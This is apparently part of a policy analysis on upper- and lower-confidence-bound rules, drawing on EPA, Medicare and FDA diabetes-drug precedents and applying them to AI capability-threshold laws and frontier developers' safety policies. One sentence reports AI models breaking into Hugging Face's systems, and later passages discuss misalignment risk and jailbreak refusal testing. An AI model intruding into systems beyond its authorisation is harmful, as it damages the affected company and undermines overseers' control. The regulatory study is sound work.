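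The new incentive has hardly begun to operate for pesticides in the European Union. *Scientific Opinion on waiving of the dog studies in the regulatory process* (2026) reports that the NOAEL is still the usual basis for pesticide limits, and that an EU regulation on what data companies must submit requires it. Researchers could test whether companies respond to the choice of statistic by comparing group sizes in pesticide dossiers with those for food additives or other products where EFSA relies more on the benchmark dose. If companies do respond, voluntary additions to the minimum design should be more common in the non-pesticide dossiers. Researchers would have to allow for the different test requirements that pesticides face.

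The toxicology case is therefore much stronger evidence for the arithmetic behind the upper-bound rule than for the prediction about behavior. It also shows how test guidelines can prevent people from acting on an incentive that the decision rule creates. If a horizon law rewarded precise estimates but fixed the test suite and the number of tasks, developers would have no permitted way to make their estimates more precise.

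### Average contamination at clean-up sites

The EPA uses an upper confidence limit in its Superfund programme, which deals with heavily contaminated land in the United States. To estimate how much of a pollutant people would take in, assessors need the average concentration across an area, but they have only a limited number of samples. EPA (1992), a bulletin for staff, recommends using the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit of the average.

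The agency says it uses the upper limit because the true average is unknown and the limit provides reasonable confidence that assessors will not underestimate it. The bulletin does not present the limit as a way to encourage sampling, but it does explain that the limit moves towards the true average as samples accumulate, which would create an incentive to sample. In the agency's experience, fewer than 10 samples per area give a poor estimate of the average, 10 to 20 a somewhat better one, and 20 to 30 a fairly consistent one.

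A worked example in the bulletin shows how far sparse data can raise the upper confidence limit above the average. Fifteen soil samples contain between 10 and 1,300 mg of chromium per kilogram, with an average of about 175. The upper limit is 502 mg/kg, nearly three times the average. The site would be assessed as if the soil were that contaminated, so a party paying for the clean-up might well find it cheaper to take more samples than to remove more soil.

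The 502 figure assumes that concentrations follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. If an analyst wrongly assumed a bell curve, the limit would be 325. With a clean-up standard of 400 mg/kg, the site would fail under the lognormal assumption and pass under the bell curve. The choice of curve could decide an AI system's class in the same way. More samples would help under either assumption. Under the bell curve, four times as many samples with the same average and spread would lower the limit to about 245.

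EPA has also described using the upper confidence limit to decide whether a site has met its clean-up standard. Under this rule, uncertainty counts against the party that wants the site declared clean.

With few or highly variable measurements, the upper limit can exceed the highest concentration measured. If collecting more data isn't practicable, EPA allows assessors to use that highest measurement instead, but warns that the true average may be even higher. The highest of a few measurements tends to be lower than the highest of many, so this exception gives a responsible party an incentive to take fewer samples. If 10% of a site is badly contaminated, five random samples have a 59% chance of missing that part entirely, while 20 samples have a 12% chance. The requirement that further sampling be impracticable keeps a responsible party from simply choosing the exception, but its effectiveness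 depends on how strictly officials apply it.

The problem of repeated runs also arises in environmental sampling. ATSDR, a US public health agency, also uses the 95% upper limit. Its guidance, *Estimating Exposure Point Concentrations*, warns that repeated samples from the same spots on a playing field are highly correlated and don't count as independent measurements.

There seems to be no before-and-after study of whether responsible parties took more samples once the agency adopted the upper limit. The agency's remarks about 10, 20 and 30 samples describe how precision varied between sites, so they don't show whether the rule caused anyone to collect more. Sampling might also have increased for other reasons, such as cheaper laboratory work or the agency's own advice on how many samples to take.

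### Medicare's lower limit

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, uses a lower confidence limit when it recovers overpayments. Contractors review a random sample of a doctor's or hospital's claims, calculate how much Medicare overpaid on them, and project the result to all the claims from the period. In most situations, contractors should demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval, according to *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The contractor Noridian's page *Extrapolation* still describes this as the recommended figure.

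The agency gives two reasons for demanding the lower limit. The demand is very likely to be less than the true overpayment, which favours the provider. The government can also recover a reasonable amount without the tight precision it might need to defend a demand for the point estimate. Contractors may demand the point estimate if they have achieved high precision and have sound statistical reasons.

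Iowa Medicaid's *Extrapolating Error Rate from Statistical Sampling to Larger Populations* (2023) gives an example from a state programme with a similar approach. Reviewers found errors in 15% of the sampled payments by value. They subtracted a margin of 4.18 percentage points for uncertainty and applied the remaining 10.82% to $1.7 million in payments, which gave a recovery of $183,940. The point estimate would have given $255,000, so subtracting the margin cost the state about $71,000.

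In Medicare reviews, the government recovers less when its estimate is imprecise, but it also controls the sample size, so it can decide when more evidence is worth the expense. Suppose a review of 100 claims gives an estimated overpayment of $1 million with a standard error of $200,000. The government would demand the lower limit, which is 1.28 standard errors below the estimate, or about $744,000. Reviewing 400 claims would halve the standard error and raise the expected demand to about $872,000, so the 300 extra reviews would be worthwhile if each cost less than about $430. Increasing the sample to 1,600 claims would add only about $64,000 more, or $53 per extra review.

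There appears to be no public evidence that contractors enlarge their samples to recover more. A contractor that receives no share of the recovery would do the extra work of a larger sample while Medicare received the extra money. CMS sets no minimum sample size and tells contractors to take their available resources into account. It also rejects complaints that a sample is too small if they ignore how the sample was drawn. The agency's second reason suggests that CMS values the lower limit partly because the limit makes small samples acceptable.

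Medicare's version of the lower-bound rule avoids the worst incentive that the rule would create for AI developers, because the provider can't make the test less precise. The contractor selects the claims at random, a statistician must approve the method, and the contractor must keep enough records for someone else to repeat the sampling. If a provider doesn't supply the records for a claim, the contractor treats the payment as improper, so withholding evidence raises the estimated overpayment. A horizon law with a lower-bound rule would need similar protections. The regulator would have to choose the tasks and the number of runs, and it could count any run that a developer failed to hand over as a success for the system.

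## The United States upper-bound rule for diabetes drugs, 2008 to 2020

From December 2008 to March 2020, the FDA judged the heart safety of new drugs for type 2 diabetes by the upper end of a confidence interval. Companies paid for the trials, and a wide interval counted against them, much as it would against an AI developer under the upper-bound rule. The FDA's rule covered one disease and had clear start and end dates, so it is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on how such a rule affects testing.

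### Heart risks that short trials left open

A company can win approval for a diabetes drug by showing that it lowers blood sugar. Heart disease is the leading cause of death among people with diabetes, and a drug that lowers their blood sugar could still cause heart attacks. Before 2008, the usual trials could not rule this out. FDA (2018), a briefing paper for a panel of outside advisers, describes them as fairly short and conducted in low-risk patients, with few heart problems.

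Such trials could establish little about the size of a drug's risk, as muraglitazar shows. Across five trials, 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 other patients. The risk ratio (the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it) was 2.23, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 4.66, so the drug might have raised the risk by only 7% or more than quadrupled it.

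In 2007 an analysis of 42 trials suggested that rosiglitazone, a drug already on sale, raised the risk of a heart attack by 43% and of cardiovascular death by 64%. The evidence was weak. The analysis left out six trials in which nobody had a heart attack or died of heart disease, as Zink (2015) points out in *Assessing the Cardiovascular Risk of Anti-Diabetic Therapies*, a lecture on the work of a group of statisticians that included FDA staff. The result for deaths also fell just short of statistical significance.

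### A limit of 1.8 before approval and 1.3 afterwards

In July 2008, FDA consulted its advisers, and most thought it reasonable to set a limit on the upper confidence bound somewhere between 1.2 and 1.4. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), the guidance issued that December, set two limits instead of one.

| Upper end of the 95% interval when the company applies | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | The company should run another large safety trial before applying |
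| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | FDA may approve the drug, but generally requires a further trial to bring the upper end below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | FDA may approve the drug, generally without a further heart trial |

FDA also warned that a point estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of its confidence interval was below 1.8. The rule was therefore a hybrid of the upper-bound and point-estimate rules. An estimate of 1.5 with an upper end just below 1.8 has a lower end of about 1.25, so the company would have shown fairly conclusively that its drug was harmful. A pure upper-bound rule with a limit of 1.8 would still accept the drug. FDA needed the warning because it had set the limit far above 1, the ratio for a drug with no effect on the heart.

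FDA's guidance was formally only a recommendation, in which "should" meant suggested, not required. But companies needed FDA's approval to sell a drug, and a 2007 law let the agency require trials after approval. *Evaluating the cardiovascular safety of new medications for type 2 diabetes* (Smith, Goldfine and Hiatt, 2016) describes the guidance as in effect a trial requirement for every new diabetes drug.

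FDA also asked companies to include older and sicker patients in their trials and to write down their method of analysis in advance. An independent committee was to decide which events counted, without knowing who had taken the drug. FDA expected trials would have to last perhaps two years or more, instead of the usual three to six months.

### The price of precision

The precision of such a trial depends on the number of events, here deaths from heart disease, heart attacks and strokes. With two groups of equal size and a drug that has little effect on risk, the standard error of the natural logarithm of the risk ratio is about 2 divided by the square root of the number of events. For a drug with a true ratio of 1 to have a 90% chance of passing, the limit has to be 1.28 standard errors further away than the usual 1.96, which gives

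$$\text{events} = \frac{4 \times (1.96 + 1.28)^2}{(\ln \text{limit})^2}$$

The result is 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 611 for a limit of 1.3. Zink gets the same figures from standard trial-design software.

This is the earlier formula for the upper-bound rule, with heart events in place of test suites, so the number of events needed again rises with the inverse square of the distance to the limit. The table shows how many events a company would need for a 90% chance of passing if its drug did affect the risk.

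| True risk ratio | Events for a limit of 1.8 | Events for a limit of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 88 | 311 |
| 1.0 | 122 | 611 |
| 1.1 | 174 | 1,507 |
| 1.2 | 256 | 6,561 |

A drug that raised the risk by 20% would be within the 1.3 limit, but to show this, its maker would need more than ten times as many events as the maker of a drug that did not raise the risk.

The number of patients a trial needs depends on how often events happen. If 3 in 100 patients have an event each year, 611 events take about 20,000 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient followed for one year). If only 1 in 100 does, they take about 61,000. FDA's request for sicker patients therefore reduced the patient-years needed for a given level of precision. *TECOS*, a trial of the drug sitagliptin, is an example of how companies planned around the formula. According to *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, the trial's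 designers assumed a yearly event rate of 2.5 to 3% and expected about 611 events over six years.

Two other trials show the difference between the limits. SUSTAIN-6 tested semaglutide before approval, against the 1.8 limit, in 3,297 patients. It was to run until at least 122 of them had had an event and the last to join had been followed for two years. SAVOR-TIMI tested saxagliptin in 16,492 patients, five times as many, and recorded 1,222 events. Median follow-up was 2.1 years in both trials.

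Having two limits let a company start selling its drug before paying for most of the testing needed for a precise risk estimate, but it exposed the public to some risk. A drug that truly raised the risk by 43%, the figure suggested for rosiglitazone and heart attacks, would have had about a one-in-four chance of passing the 1.8 limit with 122 events. Its chance of passing the 1.3 limit with 611 events would have been less than one in a thousand. If it passed the first limit, patients could have taken it for years while the larger trial ran.

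Some companies tried to save time by using one trial for both limits. The makers of canagliflozin and alogliptin included early results from unfinished trials in the evidence they submitted before approval. Zink warns that if those early results leaked, it might become impossible to finish the trial. Zink's example design sets stricter standards for the early analyses, because repeated testing gives a drug more chances to pass by luck.

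### How much more evidence companies produced

FDA's briefing paper compares the events recorded for three drugs in their original applications with those recorded in the later heart trials. The agency treats the original applications as typical of the period before the guidance. The right-hand columns below show the precision these event counts would give with two groups of equal size.

| Drug | Events in application | Events in later trial | Upper end as a multiple of the estimate, before | After |
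|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 40 | 1,222 | 1.9 | 1.12 |
| Liraglutide | 38 | 1,302 | 1.9 | 1.11 |
| Alogliptin | 18 | 621 | 2.5 | 1.17 |

The number of events rose 30-fold or more for each drug. The counts are not strictly comparable, because the early ones came from doctors' routine reports and the later ones from committees that checked each case. But stricter checking would tend to reduce the later counts, so it can't explain the rise.

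PolicyMed's *FDA Regulations Doubles Review Time and Quadruples Trial Size for Diabetes Therapies* summarises a study by Viereck and Boudes (2011) that compared applications for four drugs of a new class, approved between 2005 and 2010, with those for two approved drugs of other types and four drugs whose applications were delayed. After the guidance, the number of patients per application rose more than 2.5-fold and the number of patient-years more than 4-fold, so companies were recruiting more patients and following them for longer on average.

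Ten drugs are a small sample, and the study ended too soon to include most of the trials the guidance prompted. Companies must also have planned some of the later applications before December 2008, since trials take years. Part of the growth may therefore have had other causes.

Viereck and Boudes also found that the FDA's review time more than doubled. Zink's group, using data up to January 2014, found no substantial delay due to heart risk between application and approval. The two findings may be compatible, because companies already waiting for a decision in 2008 had to meet a standard they hadn't planned for, while later ones could design their trials around it.

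By 2016, Smith and colleagues had counted 17 large trials, finished or under way, with more than 140,000 patients in total, an average of over 8,000 per trial. Because the count has no comparison group, it cannot show how many of these trials companies would have run without the rule.

Companies also had a commercial reason to run large trials, since they could advertise a drug that protected the heart. By the same formula, a company needs about 840 events for a 90% chance of showing that a drug that cuts the risk by 20% is better than a placebo. EXAMINE, the alogliptin trial, stopped at 621 events, just above the 611 needed for the 1.3 limit. SAVOR-TIMI and LEADER (the liraglutide trial) each recorded about twice the number needed, so the rule can explain at most about half of the events in those two trials.

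### Drugs that companies did not develop

The models of costly testing predict that some companies will give up when precision costs more than approval is worth. In a study published in 2017, researchers looked for this effect in two commercial databases of drug development. They compared diabetes drugs with drugs for other digestive and metabolic conditions, before and after the guidance. This helps separate the effect of the guidance from events that affected both groups, such as the financial crisis.

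The rate at which diabetes drugs entered phase 2, the mid-sized trials that come before the large ones, fell by 31% relative to the comparison drugs. The share of those diabetes drugs with a new biological mechanism rose from 49% to 72%. If the absolute number of diabetes drugs entering phase 2 also fell by 31%, then the number with new mechanisms hardly changed, while the number with familiar ones fell by about 60%.

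That would make commercial sense, because a drug that resembles several others will probably sell less, but its maker still had to pay for a trial that recorded the same number of heart events. The formula did not include what FDA already knew about similar drugs.

The study's comparison works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the guidance. They might not have, because the rosiglitazone scare could have discouraged investors in diabetes drugs on its own, and several successful drugs had already crowded the market. The researchers found no relative change in the number of drugs entering phase 1 or phase 3. If the guidance had removed promising drugs, the number entering phase 3 should eventually have fallen, although the fall might have come too late for the study or been too small to detect. The drugs that reached phase 3 also did not become measurably better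 at lowering blood sugar.

*After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials* (2018), a news report in Evidence-Based Diabetes Management, cites a paper published by the American Diabetes Association that rejected the claim that the guidance discouraged research. But the paper acknowledged that the trials added to the price of drugs.

A simulation published in 2014 compared the effects of the December guidance over 35 years with those of a draft that FDA had issued in February 2008, before the heart requirement. In the simulation, patients lost a net 1.80 million years of life under the December version. Delays accounted for 0.18 million of the years lost and drugs missing from the market for 1.64 million, while avoiding drugs that harmed the heart saved only 0.02 million.

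More than 90% of that loss depends on the assumption that research budgets were fixed, so that every dollar spent on a heart trial was taken from another drug. If companies instead raised their budgets or their prices, fewer drugs would have been lost. The simulation also counted the heart trials as a way to detect harm, and it was published before they showed that some of the drugs prevented heart attacks and deaths.

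### What the trials found

Heart trials of eight drugs had finished by October 2018. None showed an excess of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths taken together. In *TECOS*, for example, the estimated ratio was 0.98 and the upper end of its confidence interval was 1.09.

These results have two possible explanations. The drugs companies were developing may never have been dangerous to the heart, in which case the rule protected nobody. Or companies may have dropped the drugs that worried them, knowing that a trial with 611 events would expose any serious harm. A drug with muraglitazar's estimated ratio of 2.23 would have had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting even the 1.8 limit in a trial with 122 events. The trials can't show which explanation is right, because nobody ran them on the drugs that companies abandoned.

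The benefits were more surprising. On 3 September 2015, Zink noted that no trial had yet shown a drug to be better than a placebo and asked whether the trials were worth the cost. Later that month, EMPA-REG OUTCOME showed that empagliflozin reduced heart risk, mainly by preventing deaths. Liraglutide and semaglutide also reduced the combined risk. According to the American College of Cardiology's *2020 FDA Guidance for Diabetes Drug Development*, guidelines now recommend drugs from the two classes these three belong to for diabetes patients with heart disease or a high risk of it. Dapagliflozin, which is in the same class as empagliflozin, became a treatment for heart failure even in people without diabetes.

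The trials also revealed harms that FDA's limit did not cover. In SAVOR-TIMI, more patients on saxagliptin than on placebo went to hospital with heart failure, which did not count towards the ratio. The increase for alogliptin was about as large but not statistically significant, possibly because that trial was shorter. In 2016 FDA added warnings to the labels of both drugs. Trials of canagliflozin found more amputations, while the trial of empagliflozin did not.

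A company could satisfy the upper-bound rule with a drug that had a serious side effect. But the trials that the rule led to could reveal the side effect, because they were large and long and doctors recorded other outcomes as well. A time-horizon law could have a similar benefit if developers had to hand over complete records of their runs, not just passes and failures.

### The vote of 2018 and the end of the rule

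In October 2018 the FDA asked its advisers whether developers should still have to rule out an unacceptable heart risk for every new diabetes drug, even if its early trials raised no concern. The advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement, and members on both sides wanted changes.

Steven Nissen, the cardiologist behind the 2007 rosiglitazone analysis, defended the heart trials, saying they had taught doctors things they could not have learned otherwise. Jennifer Green of the Duke Clinical Research Institute told the panel there was "no substitute" for large randomised trials of each drug. Others said ten years of results justified a lighter approach, such as asking for a heart trial only when earlier studies suggested a heart risk.

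FDA chose the lighter approach. In March 2020 it announced in the Federal Register (2020) that it was withdrawing the 2008 guidance, giving as its reason that no heart trial had found an increased risk of the kind the guidance was meant to exclude. Its replacement, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), has no general limit on the risk ratio. It sets quotas for the amount of testing instead:

- at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug in phase 3 trials
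- at least 1,500 patients treated for a year or more, and 500 for two years or more
- at least 500 patients with moderate or severe kidney disease, 600 with heart or artery disease and 600 over the age of 65, with at least 1,200 different patients across these groups

FDA may still ask a company to rule out a particular degree of risk if early evidence raises a concern. In a press release, FDA (2020) said that the old approach had provided reassurance for millions of patients and that the new one would give broader safety information.

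The quotas require much less precision about heart risk. A trial with 4,000 patient-years on the drug and the same number in a comparison group would produce about 80 events in total at a yearly rate of 1%, or 240 at 3%. That is roughly enough to meet the old 1.8 limit but far short of the 611 events needed for the 1.3 limit. A company also gains nothing under the quotas by testing more than the minimum.

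Regulators who set a quota must decide what to count. The FDA asked the public whether the number of patients or the number of patient-years mattered more. Lawmakers who put a quota in a horizon law would face a similar choice between counting tasks and counting runs. A developer would prefer a quota of runs, since it could meet one with little effort by repeating old tasks.

FDA has withdrawn the old rule, but the replacement is still a draft. In May 2026, six years after publication, FDA's website marked it "Not for implementation". It is not in FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), but that list covers only new and revised drafts, so it would not show a plan to finalize this one.

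Large heart trials have continued. On 28 August 2026, FDA approved Eli Lilly's drug Mounjaro for reducing heart risk in people with type 2 diabetes (Park, 2026, *Mounjaro Is Now Approved to Lower the Risk of Heart Events*). The evidence came from a trial of 13,299 patients in 30 countries. The trial compared Mounjaro with dulaglutide, which was already known to protect the heart (Smith, 2026, *FDA Approves Mounjaro to Reduce Cardiovascular Risk in Type 2 Diabetes*). Lilly may have begun planning the trial under the old rule, but the approval shows that a company can have a commercial reason to pay for this much precision.

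### What carries over to AI

The diabetes case is good evidence that companies will pay for precise estimates when they cannot sell a product without them. It is weaker evidence for choosing an upper-bound rule over a point-estimate rule, because the FDA's previous system had no numerical limit on heart risk. The agency might have got similar trials by requiring 611 events.

The incentive was also stronger than it would be under most horizon laws. A drug company that failed to get the upper bound below 1.8 could expect to lose the entire US market. An AI developer without clearance would lose much less, unless the stricter class amounted to a ban. Developers would therefore probably pay for less precision than drug companies did, and more of them would give up on clearance.

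FDA's control over the method matters at least as much. A randomised trial assigns the drug by chance, so both groups start with similar risk. Unusually sick patients raise the number of events in both groups and have little effect on the ratio between the groups' event rates. A horizon has no such comparison unless the law requires each new system to be measured against a reference system.

Even a randomised trial can make a harmful drug look safer than it is. Suppose a drug truly raises the risk by 80%, but half the patients assigned to it stop taking it immediately. The trial would then measure an increase of about 40%, and the drug's chance of passing the 1.8 limit with 122 events would rise from 2.5% to 28%. Drug regulators can check for this problem by looking at how many patients stopped treatment, much as an AI regulator would have to check for weak elicitation.

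Drug companies also had a commercial reason to run larger trials than the rule required, since they might discover a benefit they could advertise. An AI developer attracts customers by showing that its system can do long tasks, but clearance depends on showing that it can't, so the market would not reward the developer for proving a low horizon more precisely than the law required.

AI also changes faster than drugs do. SAVOR-TIMI followed its patients for a median of 2.1 years, and saxagliptin did not change in that time. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizons of the best AI systems would double seven times in the same period. A horizon test takes only weeks once the tasks exist, so a developer could finish one while its system was still current. But an arrangement like FDA's, with a loose limit before release and a strict one later, would work only if the second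 test followed within weeks or months.

FDA could also relax its rule because evidence about the drugs accumulated. Eight reassuring trials provided some evidence about the next drug of the same class. A run of AI systems with horizons below the limit would provide much weaker evidence about the next system, because developers are trying to make each system more capable than the last.

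## How AI developers test and report when a threshold is near

No AI developer has yet faced a legal limit on time horizons, so nobody has observed how developers would test under one. The closest evidence comes from the leading companies' own safety policies. These commit a company to testing each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping people to make biological weapons, and to applying stronger safeguards if the model reaches a threshold. When it is unclear whether a model has reached a threshold, some policies treat it as if it has, much as the upper-bound rule would. But the company writes the rule, runs the tests and judges the results, and it defines the thresholds with verbal descriptions instead of a number of hours.

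### Accepting stricter safeguards in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. It had released all its earlier models under the weaker ASL-2. Its policy required the stricter level if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. The policy is structured like an upper-bound rule, but it sets no confidence level and doesn't define "sufficiently far".

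The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below it. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards, but applied them anyway. It planned to keep testing and might relax the safeguards if the results were reassuring.

Anthropic applied the stricter class before proving whether the model needed it, which may have been the cheaper choice. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the safeguards before it had a model that needed them, because it expected its next models to come closer to the threshold. Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million to build and $1 million per model to run, and proving one model safe without them costs $5 million. If the next model will need them anyway,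 clearing the current one would save only $1 million and delay the $20 million expense by a few months, which isn't worth $5 million.

In the models of costly testing, the value of clearance is fixed. In this case, that value depends on what the developer expects to build next, and it falls once the safeguards exist. Consistent with this account, in July 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8, so the stricter class was by then the norm for its Opus models.

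Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic did produce evidence about a higher threshold, ruling out the need for ASL-4, the next level up. Hossain and colleagues' model predicts that a company will provide proof where its AI model is well below a limit and accept the stricter class where it is close. But one release is weak support for that prediction, and a company that simply wanted to be careful would have done the same.

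OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use a computer. Its policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" threshold for biology, which a model reaches if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card*, the company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of this and treated the system as High as a precaution. (A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a new model.)

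ChatGPT Agent scored about the same as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on tests of dangerous capabilities, according to the blog post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*. The post adds that this was the first time OpenAI's case for safety had depended on its safeguards and not just on a lack of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI probably moved the system into the stricter class because it judged that it could no longer rule out such capabilities from the scores.

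The next month, OpenAI repeated the precaution for GPT-5's reasoning model in nearly the same words. More testing had not settled the question, though a month is a short time to gather this kind of evidence. An uplift trial directly tests whether a model helps novices by comparing people who use it with people who don't, but it requires volunteers, supervision and time. Anthropic ran two such trials for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario, so a company may still gather difficult evidence after accepting stricter safeguards.

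Google's policy works more like a fixed lower limit. The company sets "alert thresholds" some way below the capability levels it considers critical. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and that it would respond by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. An alert that triggers testing gives the company a reason to collect evidence before a model gets close to the critical level. It doesn't give the company a reason to make its tests more precise, because the alert threshold stays the same however good the tests are.

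### The Astra decision of August 2026

The best-documented recent case concerns hacking. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when told only the general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It immediately tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It kept testing the model and said that government agencies and outside safety organisations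 would also test it.

In this case, doubt led OpenAI both to treat the model more strictly and to test it more. OpenAI had first said it could not rule out that the model met the threshold. By 3 September, when it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, it had concluded that the model did meet it. The accompanying restrictions included stricter isolation and encryption of the model's saved copies, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

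OpenAI said that it had scaled up tests of whether its safeguards were strong enough for a model with these abilities. Much of the extra work therefore had a different purpose from the capability testing that an upper-bound rule is meant to encourage. Once a company accepts the stricter class, it has less reason to measure exactly how capable the model is and more reason to test whether its safeguards work. A horizon law could have the same effect if the stricter class required developers to show that their safeguards worked. Developers that stopped seeking clearance would then give the public better evidence about their safeguards but little about their systems' horizons.

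The threshold's effect is hard to separate from other events at OpenAI. Shortly before the announcement, OpenAI's models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stressed that Astra was not involved, but it had already tightened its controls on training and testing because of the incident. A second incident soon afterwards would have been very damaging. The announcement also signalled to customers and investors that OpenAI had an exceptionally capable model on the way, a benefit that few drug companies get from a safety warning.

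The stricter class also cost OpenAI much less than a ban would have. The company released Astra 27 days after the announcement. If a law had kept the model off the market for a year, OpenAI might have argued that its first tests were inconclusive and paid for many more. The case therefore shows that a developer will put its own model in the stricter class when in doubt if it can still sell the model soon afterwards, but not how much testing a developer would pay for when more money is at stake.

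### Judging AI research ability without a decisive test

Thresholds for AI research are closer to a horizon limit, because they concern long technical work that a system does with little help. By 2026, the tests for these thresholds, such as METR's public suite, had largely stopped distinguishing between the best models.

Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy in February 2026. The new version puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2* of an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card. Mythos Preview was the first model assessed under it. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model, according to the summary's *Overview*.

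Part of the evidence was a trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale and so can keep rising after any single test is saturated. Anthropic found that progress on the index had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on when the faster period is taken to begin. It attributed the speedup to advances by human researchers, not to AI doing the research.

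More runs can't fix the weakness in this evidence. The choice of date alone changes the estimate by a factor of 2.3, as large as the gap between METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5 and its upper bound. Even an exact figure for the speed-up would not show how much of it AI had caused. By July, Anthropic was describing the threshold as dramatic acceleration attributable to AI, so a developer under such a rule could accept every measurement and still argue that its system was below the limit.

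In May 2025 Anthropic put Opus 4 in the stricter class because it was uncertain about weapons risks. In 2026 Anthropic was increasingly uncertain about AI research risks, but it kept the newer model below that threshold because its best judgement was still that the model had not crossed it. This is closer to a point-estimate rule. The change was not necessarily a way to avoid stricter safeguards, since the two thresholds concern different dangers and safeguards against the automation of research might be much harder to design.

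In September 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, citing its increased uncertainty after recent incidents. For AI research, it judged the risk low by comparing the models with its own staff and looking at the trend in progress, and it reported that tests by METR were consistent with this conclusion.

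METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans to go beyond testing single models and assess whole companies for the risk of losing control of AI systems. Besides capability tests, METR planned to use real-world effects, extrapolation and information requested from the companies. These additional sources can be more informative than a test suite on which models already score near the maximum, but they are harder to turn into a confidence interval, and a developer controls much of the information.

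Outsiders have disputed Anthropic's judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) accuses the company of gaslighting its readers about AI research. When a decision rests on several kinds of evidence with no fixed weights, a critic and a company can read the same card and disagree without either making a statistical error.

OpenAI reached the opposite result for its own model in the same month, November, when it placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the High threshold for AI self-improvement, but not the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In July it had placed none of its GPT-5.6 models at that threshold. Astra and Sol had the same ratings for cybersecurity and biology, so they differed only in the self-improvement category (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI with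 admitting that Astra had reached the threshold instead of avoiding the question.

OpenAI's decision is evidence that a company will sometimes classify its best model in a way that goes against its apparent commercial interest. But OpenAI was still able to release Astra, with more monitoring, and customers were unlikely to mind that the model was good at AI research.

A company can also change the threshold. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that Anthropic's policy did not publicly define ASL-4 when the company released Opus 4 under ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for both AI research and new biological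 and chemical weapons.

AI companies have good reasons to revise a threshold written before anyone had seen a model near it. But a company that can revise its own threshold can do so instead of testing, and it would lose that option if the threshold were set by law. The restraint a company shows under its own policy may therefore overstate how readily it would accept a legal classification that it could not redefine.

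### How system cards state uncertainty

To check a horizon estimate, a reader needs at least the interval, the number of tasks and the number of runs per task. Three sets of models released in late 2026 show how companies report threshold decisions.

| Models | Threshold | Stated result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Critical, cybersecurity | Meets it | Internal tests and expert assessments |
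| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) | New biological and chemical weapons | Below it, "with some uncertainty" | Overall judgement |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November) | High, AI self-improvement | Astra meets it, Sol does not | A set of tests named for this threshold |

The reported results are verdicts, and the thresholds have no unit, which limits what a confidence interval could add. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of hacking problems, with an interval from 62% to 78%. To compare that interval with a threshold that refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", someone must first decide which test score corresponds to the threshold. That decision may be much less certain than the score. A time-horizon limit has the advantage that the limit and the measurement are both in hours, although errors remain in the human completion times and the fitted curve.

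OpenAI does publish intervals where it measures safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model give harmful help) that each model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, so the results depend less on whether a model was trained against the same attacker. In a test with images, OpenAI describes a decline in one category as not statistically significant.

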